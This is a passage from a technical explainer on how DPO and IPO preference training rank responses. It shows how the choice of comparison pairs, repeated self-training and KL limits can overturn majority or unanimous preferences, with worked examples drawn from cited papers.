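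Nor does IPO remove the majority failure. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues give its optimum for any set of preference shares. If annotators judge pairs of responses drawn independently from a distribution μ, then

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( (1/beta) · sum over z of μ(z)·P(y≻z) ),

with P(y≻y) set to 1/2. The sum is an average preference share between 0 and 1, so training can shift the log-odds of two responses by at most 1/beta. When μ is uniform, the sum ranks responses by Borda score, just as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

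In the three-response example, the averages are 0.70 for a, 0.43 for c and 0.37 for b. With beta at 0.1 and a uniform reference, IPO assigns probability 0.90 to a, 0.06 to c and 0.03 to b. This ranking matches the unanimous preference for a over b but places c above b, against the majority.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed choice of μ prevents such failures, by constructing for every μ a population whose Condorcet winner doesn't get the highest probability. When μ is uniform, response 1 in their construction beats responses 2 and 3 with shares of 58%, and response 2 beats response 3 with a share of 92%. The averages are 56% for response 1 and 61% for response 2, so IPO prefers response 2. They also show that IPO always returns the majority ranking if, whenever x ranks above y and y above z, the share for x over z is at least as large as the shares for x over y and y over z. Every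 Bradley–Terry population meets this condition, but the example with responses a, b and c doesn't, because everyone prefers a to b and only 60% prefer a to c.

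## How the choice of pairs to compare changes the ranking

DPO's implicit rewards are guaranteed to follow the Borda ranking only if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. When some responses appear in more comparisons than others, the ranking depends on the choice of pairs as well as on people's preferences. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence.

### The sampling-weighted condition

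Suppose a developer builds each pair by drawing two responses independently from a distribution μ. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues derive the condition that DPO's implicit rewards satisfy at the optimum, for a tabular policy with unlimited labels. For every response y,

sum over z of μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of μ(z) · P(y≻z),

with P(y≻y) set to 1/2. The right side is y's average preference share, weighted by how often each opponent comes up. The left side is the same average according to the fitted rewards. If μ is uniform, this is the Borda condition.

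DPO ranks responses by their μ-weighted average share, by the same argument as for Borda scores. This average also appears in the closed-form solution of identity preference optimization (IPO), so with the same μ, the two methods rank responses by log-ratio in the same order, although the gaps between the log-ratios differ.

Chen and colleagues also state that a unique optimum exists for any preference shares, but their proof shows only that there is at most one. If some response never loses, there is no optimum.

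They also prove that the solution is the same for every μ if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they do, the true rewards satisfy the condition whatever the weights are. For the converse, suppose μ puts nearly all its weight on two responses, a and b. The fit then has to match P(a≻b) almost exactly. A single set of rewards that is optimal for every μ must therefore match the preference probability for every pair, so the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

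*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large statistical literature showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true rewards when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a tabular policy, the choice of pairs then affects only how many labels are needed to recover them. A restricted policy can depend on how often each pair is compared even when the data follow the model, as in the one-parameter example where DPO made the best response the least probable.

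### Reordering the three-response example

In the running example (60% a≻b≻c, 40% c≻a≻b), the weighted averages are

- a: 0.5·μ(a) + μ(b) + 0.6·μ(c);
- b: 0.5·μ(b) + 0.6·μ(c);
- c: 0.4·μ(a) + 0.4·μ(b) + 0.5·μ(c).

The difference between c's average and b's is 0.4·μ(a) − 0.1·(μ(b) + μ(c)), which is positive exactly when μ(a) is above 0.2. The order of b and c therefore depends on how often a appears.

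| μ(a) | μ(b) and μ(c), each | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.31 | a≻c≻b |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | a first, b and c tied |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0 | −0.21 | a≻b≻c |

Each person's preferences stay the same across the rows. When a is compared less often, c's wins over a count for less, and the direct comparison of b and c, which b wins by 60 to 40, decides the order.

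In the altered example, where the other 40% rank b≻c≻a, uniform sampling puts b first although a is the Condorcet winner. By the same calculation, a comes first if c makes up less than 20% of the draws.

This kind of reweighting can't cause a Pareto failure when each person's ranking is consistent. The argument used for Borda scores applies here too. If everyone prefers a to b, a's weighted average is higher than b's by at least (μ(a) + μ(b))/2.

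### Uneven counts that reverse a unanimous preference

Drawing the two responses in each pair independently limits how uneven the comparisons can be, because two responses that are both drawn often must also be compared with each other often. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between two anonymous models, doesn't draw its pairs this way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it deliberately oversamples new and highly ranked models. They see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to pairs whose members aren't drawn independently.

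If n(y, z) is the number of comparisons between y and z, the condition for any set of counts is

sum over z of n(y, z) · (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)) = 0 for every response y.

The following worked derivation shows that this condition permits a Pareto failure even for a tabular policy. Half the people rank w≻x≻y≻z and the other half rank y≻z≻w≻x. Everyone prefers w to x and y to z, and people split evenly on every other pair. Suppose annotators compare w with z 100 times, x with y 100 times, y with z nine times and w with x once. They never compare w with y or x with z, and the labels match the preference shares. The conditions for w, x and y become

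100 · (σ(r(w) − r(z)) − 0.5) = σ(r(x) − r(w)),

100 · (σ(r(y) − r(x)) − 0.5) = σ(r(x) − r(w)),

100 · (σ(r(y) − r(x)) − 0.5) = 9 · σ(r(z) − r(y)),

and the condition for z follows from these three. A value of σ is never above 1, so the first two equations keep w within about 0.04 of z, and x within about 0.04 of y. The lead of x over w must then be almost the same as the lead of y over z. Call both of them g. Combining the last two equations gives σ(g) = 9·σ(−g), or g = log 9, which is about 2.20.

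Solving the equations without this approximation gives rewards of 2.20 for y, 2.17 for x, 0.04 for w and 0 for z. x's reward is 2.13 higher than w's, although everyone prefers w to x.

| Pair | Comparisons | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| w over z | 100 | 50% | 50.9% |
| x over y | 100 | 50% | 49.1% |
| y over z | 9 | 100% | 90.1% |
| w over x | 1 | 100% | 10.6% |

With these rewards, both sides of all three equations are about 0.894. The loss is convex, so these rewards minimize it. Giving w and x equal rewards would raise the total loss from 141.8 to 144.9.

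The failure arises because the two evenly split pairs keep the fitted rewards of w and z close together, and likewise those of x and y. The gap between x and w is therefore almost the same as the gap between y and z. The comparisons of these two pairs push that gap in opposite directions, and the nine labels on y and z outweigh the one on w and x. Multiplying every count by a thousand doesn't change the result. Reducing the 100 comparisons on each evenly split pair to two still leaves x ahead of w by about 0.22. If annotators also compare each of the two missing pairs once in the original dataset, with evenly split labels, x leads by about 1.5.

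Four responses are the fewest that allow the fitted rewards to reverse a unanimous preference, provided that the labels on each pair come from the same mix of people. Suppose there are only three responses, a, b and z, and everyone prefers a to b. Any fit with finite rewards underestimates how often a beats b. To balance this error, it must overestimate how often a beats z and underestimate how often b beats z. Since a beats z at least as often as b does in the labels, a still gets a higher reward than b.

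The Pareto proof by Noothigattu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because its condition is based on label counts. The preferred response must have fewer losses than the other against every third response. Here w has 50 losses to z and x has none, because nobody compared x with z, so the theorem doesn't apply to w and x. The example is still a Pareto violation under the definition of Kim and colleagues, which uses people's rankings. With a uniform reference model, the DPO policy gives x a higher probability than w.

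Counting labels makes sense if the counts reflect what people prefer. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that they will, since a large enough dataset is very likely to meet their condition if every annotator values a above b. This argument holds only if annotators compare a with the other responses about as often as they compare b with them. Noothigattu and colleagues state this assumption for a related result about how the fit changes when one annotator comes to like a response more, but not for the Pareto result.

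They also show that these fits fail an axiom called separability, which requires that if two datasets each rank a above b, the merged dataset does too. Suppose annotators compare a and b only with c. Among people who like c, a wins 30 of 100 comparisons and b wins 2 of 10. Among people who dislike c, a wins 9 of 10 and b wins 80 of 100. Each group's dataset ranks a above b, but in the merged dataset a wins 39 of 110 and b wins 82 of 110, so the fit ranks b first. If the annotators within each group share the same rewards and choose noisily, every one of them values a above b. Merging can therefore violate Pareto with only three responses, because the first group mostly compared a with c and the second mostly compared b with c.

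### What better sampling can restore

No fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every population, but Chen and colleagues prove that for any given population with a Condorcet winner, some μ does. If nearly every response drawn from μ is the winner, the winner's average share is close to 1/2, because it is mostly compared with itself. Every other response is also mostly compared with the winner, so it averages less than 1/2.

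The result extends to populations without a Condorcet winner through the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every outsider by majority. Some μ ranks every member of the Smith set above every outsider. The proof uses a mixture of members against which each member has an average win rate of at least 1/2 and each outsider has an average win rate below 1/2.

The paper states these ranking results only for IPO, but they also hold for DPO's implicit rewards whenever a finite optimum exists, because both methods order responses by the same weighted average. Choosing the right μ is difficult in practice because it depends on the preferences the developer is trying to learn. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating these preferences from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. They consider the required distributions plausible because a well-trained model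 writes good responses more often than bad ones.

Sampling good responses more often helps the winner but can put the other responses in the wrong order. In the three-response example, a is the best response, and c overtakes b once a makes up more than 20% of the draws. With three responses and strict majorities, it is safer to draw the middle response almost every time, which is b in both versions of the example. The top response then has an average win rate above 1/2, the middle one about 1/2 and the bottom one below 1/2.

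With four responses, there may be no distribution that recovers the majority ranking. Chen and colleagues state this result, but the matrix in their proof doesn't establish it, because drawing mostly the second response recovers the majority ranking for that matrix. The following shares do establish it, and a population of people with consistent rankings can produce them.

| | over 2 | over 3 | over 4 |
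|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Response 2 | – | 95% | 75% |
| Response 3 | – | – | 60% |

The majority ranking is 1≻2≻3≻4. Response 1 has a higher average than response 2 only if μ(1) + μ(2) is more than twice μ(3) + μ(4). Response 3 has a higher average than response 4 only if μ(3) + μ(4) is more than twice μ(1) + μ(2). No distribution μ can satisfy both conditions, so neither DPO nor IPO can return this ranking when pairs are drawn independently.

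Bad sampling can also push the Condorcet winner down to any position except last. Suppose response 1 beats responses 2, 3 and 4 with a 51% share each time, while 2 beats 3 and 4, and 3 beats 4, each with a 99% share. If μ draws response 4 nearly every time, responses 2 and 3 average about 99% and response 1 about 51%, so the Condorcet winner ranks third. No μ causes a reversal if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that the winning share never shrinks as two responses get further apart in the majority ranking.

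The choice of pairs also affects how concentrated the policy becomes. For IPO with strongly transitive preferences, Chen and colleagues give conditions under which drawing high-ranked responses more often widens the gaps between responses. For DPO, they prove a weaker result, that a weighted total of the gaps shrinks when the developer makes μ slightly more even or draws the lowest-ranked response slightly more often. The full theorem contains an error term that is negligible only when the implicit rewards are far apart. The result can't apply to Bradley–Terry preferences, because DPO's solution doesn't depend on μ there.

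### Training repeatedly on the model's own responses

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write the new responses that annotators compare. Chen and colleagues describe this process with two settings, α and λ. The reference model's log-probabilities are a weighted average of the latest model's, with weight α, and those of a fixed base model. Under the sampling distribution μ, a response comes from the latest model with probability λ and otherwise from a fixed source. Chen and colleagues prove results on cycling, collapse and stability for both IPO and DPO.

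Repeated training on pairs sampled from the latest model can repair a majority failure. The altered example shows this with beta at 0.1 and a uniform reference model in every round. The first round samples pairs evenly and gives a probability of 0.95 to b, 0.05 to a and almost nothing to c. If all the new pairs come from this model, c hardly ever appears. The next fit then depends on the direct comparison of a and b, which a wins by 60 to 40, so a's probability rises to 0.98. After further rounds it settles at about 0.97.

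In the original example, c still ranks above b, although 60% of people prefer b to c. The model mostly writes a from the first round on, so nearly every comparison involves a, and c stays above b because it sometimes beats a. In the second round, the model writes c about 1.7% of the time and b almost never.

When majority preferences form a cycle, training may never settle. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with a share of 1/2 + g, and the base model and the fixed source are uniform. An even split between the three is then a fixed point of the process. Converted to the original DPO convention for beta, the paper's result for DPO is that this fixed point is unstable when

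α² + 16·g²·λ² / (3·beta²) > 1.

When the even split is unstable, a policy that starts near it spirals away. In the earlier example of a cycle, where three equal groups hold different rankings, the shares are 2/3 and g is 1/6. With a fixed reference and all responses drawn from the latest model, the even split is unstable if beta is below about 0.38. With beta at 0.1, it is unstable if λ exceeds about 0.26. IPO's formula lacks the factor of 16, so its threshold for beta is four times lower, at about 0.10. If the reference always equals the latest model, DPO is unstable at every beta unless λ is zero.

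Preferences that are strictly strongly transitive lead to collapse instead. If α is 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always writing the top response. If α is below 1, the policy keeps a share of the base model but still approaches that extreme as beta·(1 − α) shrinks, because under the update rule each response's log-ratio to the base model converges to its implicit reward divided by beta·(1 − α), up to a constant. Training repeatedly with beta at 0.1 and α at 0.9 concentrates the policy as much as a single round with beta at 0.01, if the implicit rewards are the same. This collapse breaks neither axiom, since the top response is the majority's choice, but the model loses almost all its variety.

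For any preferences that keep the implicit rewards bounded, the paper proves that DPO converges to a single policy if

α + λ / (beta·m²·s) < 1.

Here m is (1 − λ) times the smallest probability in the fixed source, and s is the slope of σ at the largest possible implicit-reward gap. The condition shows that stable settings exist, but it is too strict to guide the choice of beta. In the same three-response cycle, with α at 0 and λ at 0.1, it requires beta above 4.4, while the even split becomes unstable only when beta is below about 0.04.

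The experiments simulate the update formulas without training a language model. They use NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, which scores responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Chen and colleagues took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a preference share. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 with cycles.

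Across the cyclic sets, IPO's oscillations grew on average as α or λ/β rose. In one example, the policy kept oscillating with α = 0.45, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.0625. Across the strongly transitive sets, raising either quantity drove the policy toward a single response. These patterns persisted in example runs where the researchers estimated each share from only five simulated labels. The paper reports similar behavior for DPO.

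The simulations support the theory's account of how the settings interact, but they provide little evidence of how often real preferences cycle. The cycles appear because the researchers judged different pairs by different attributes, and even then only 1.6% of the prompts were cyclic. The analysis also leaves out the one-third of prompts that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. Those are the cases where a majority ranking may exist but the choice of pairs can change the order DPO learns.

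### The effect on average satisfaction

Gölz and colleagues measure a different effect of badly chosen pairs, the loss in average user utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably users choose what they like better and is unrelated to DPO's beta. If a user picks the worst response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach within the same KL limit to the trained policy's average utility. In their setting, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same distortion. Without a KL limit and with independently drawn pairs, it is at most about 5.5 when β is 4.6. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in β if the pairs come from a very different distribution than the reference model. In their example, one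 of three responses, c, appears in most of the comparisons, but the reference model almost never writes it. The fit ranks the other two responses by how they do against c, which can favor the one that users value far less. The KL limit prevents the policy from writing c often, so the policy puts nearly all its probability on that worse response. If the developer doesn't draw the two members of a pair independently, the distortion has no upper bound at any β. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the KL limit. Its distortion is at most about 2.3 when β is 4.6, however the developer chooses the pairs.
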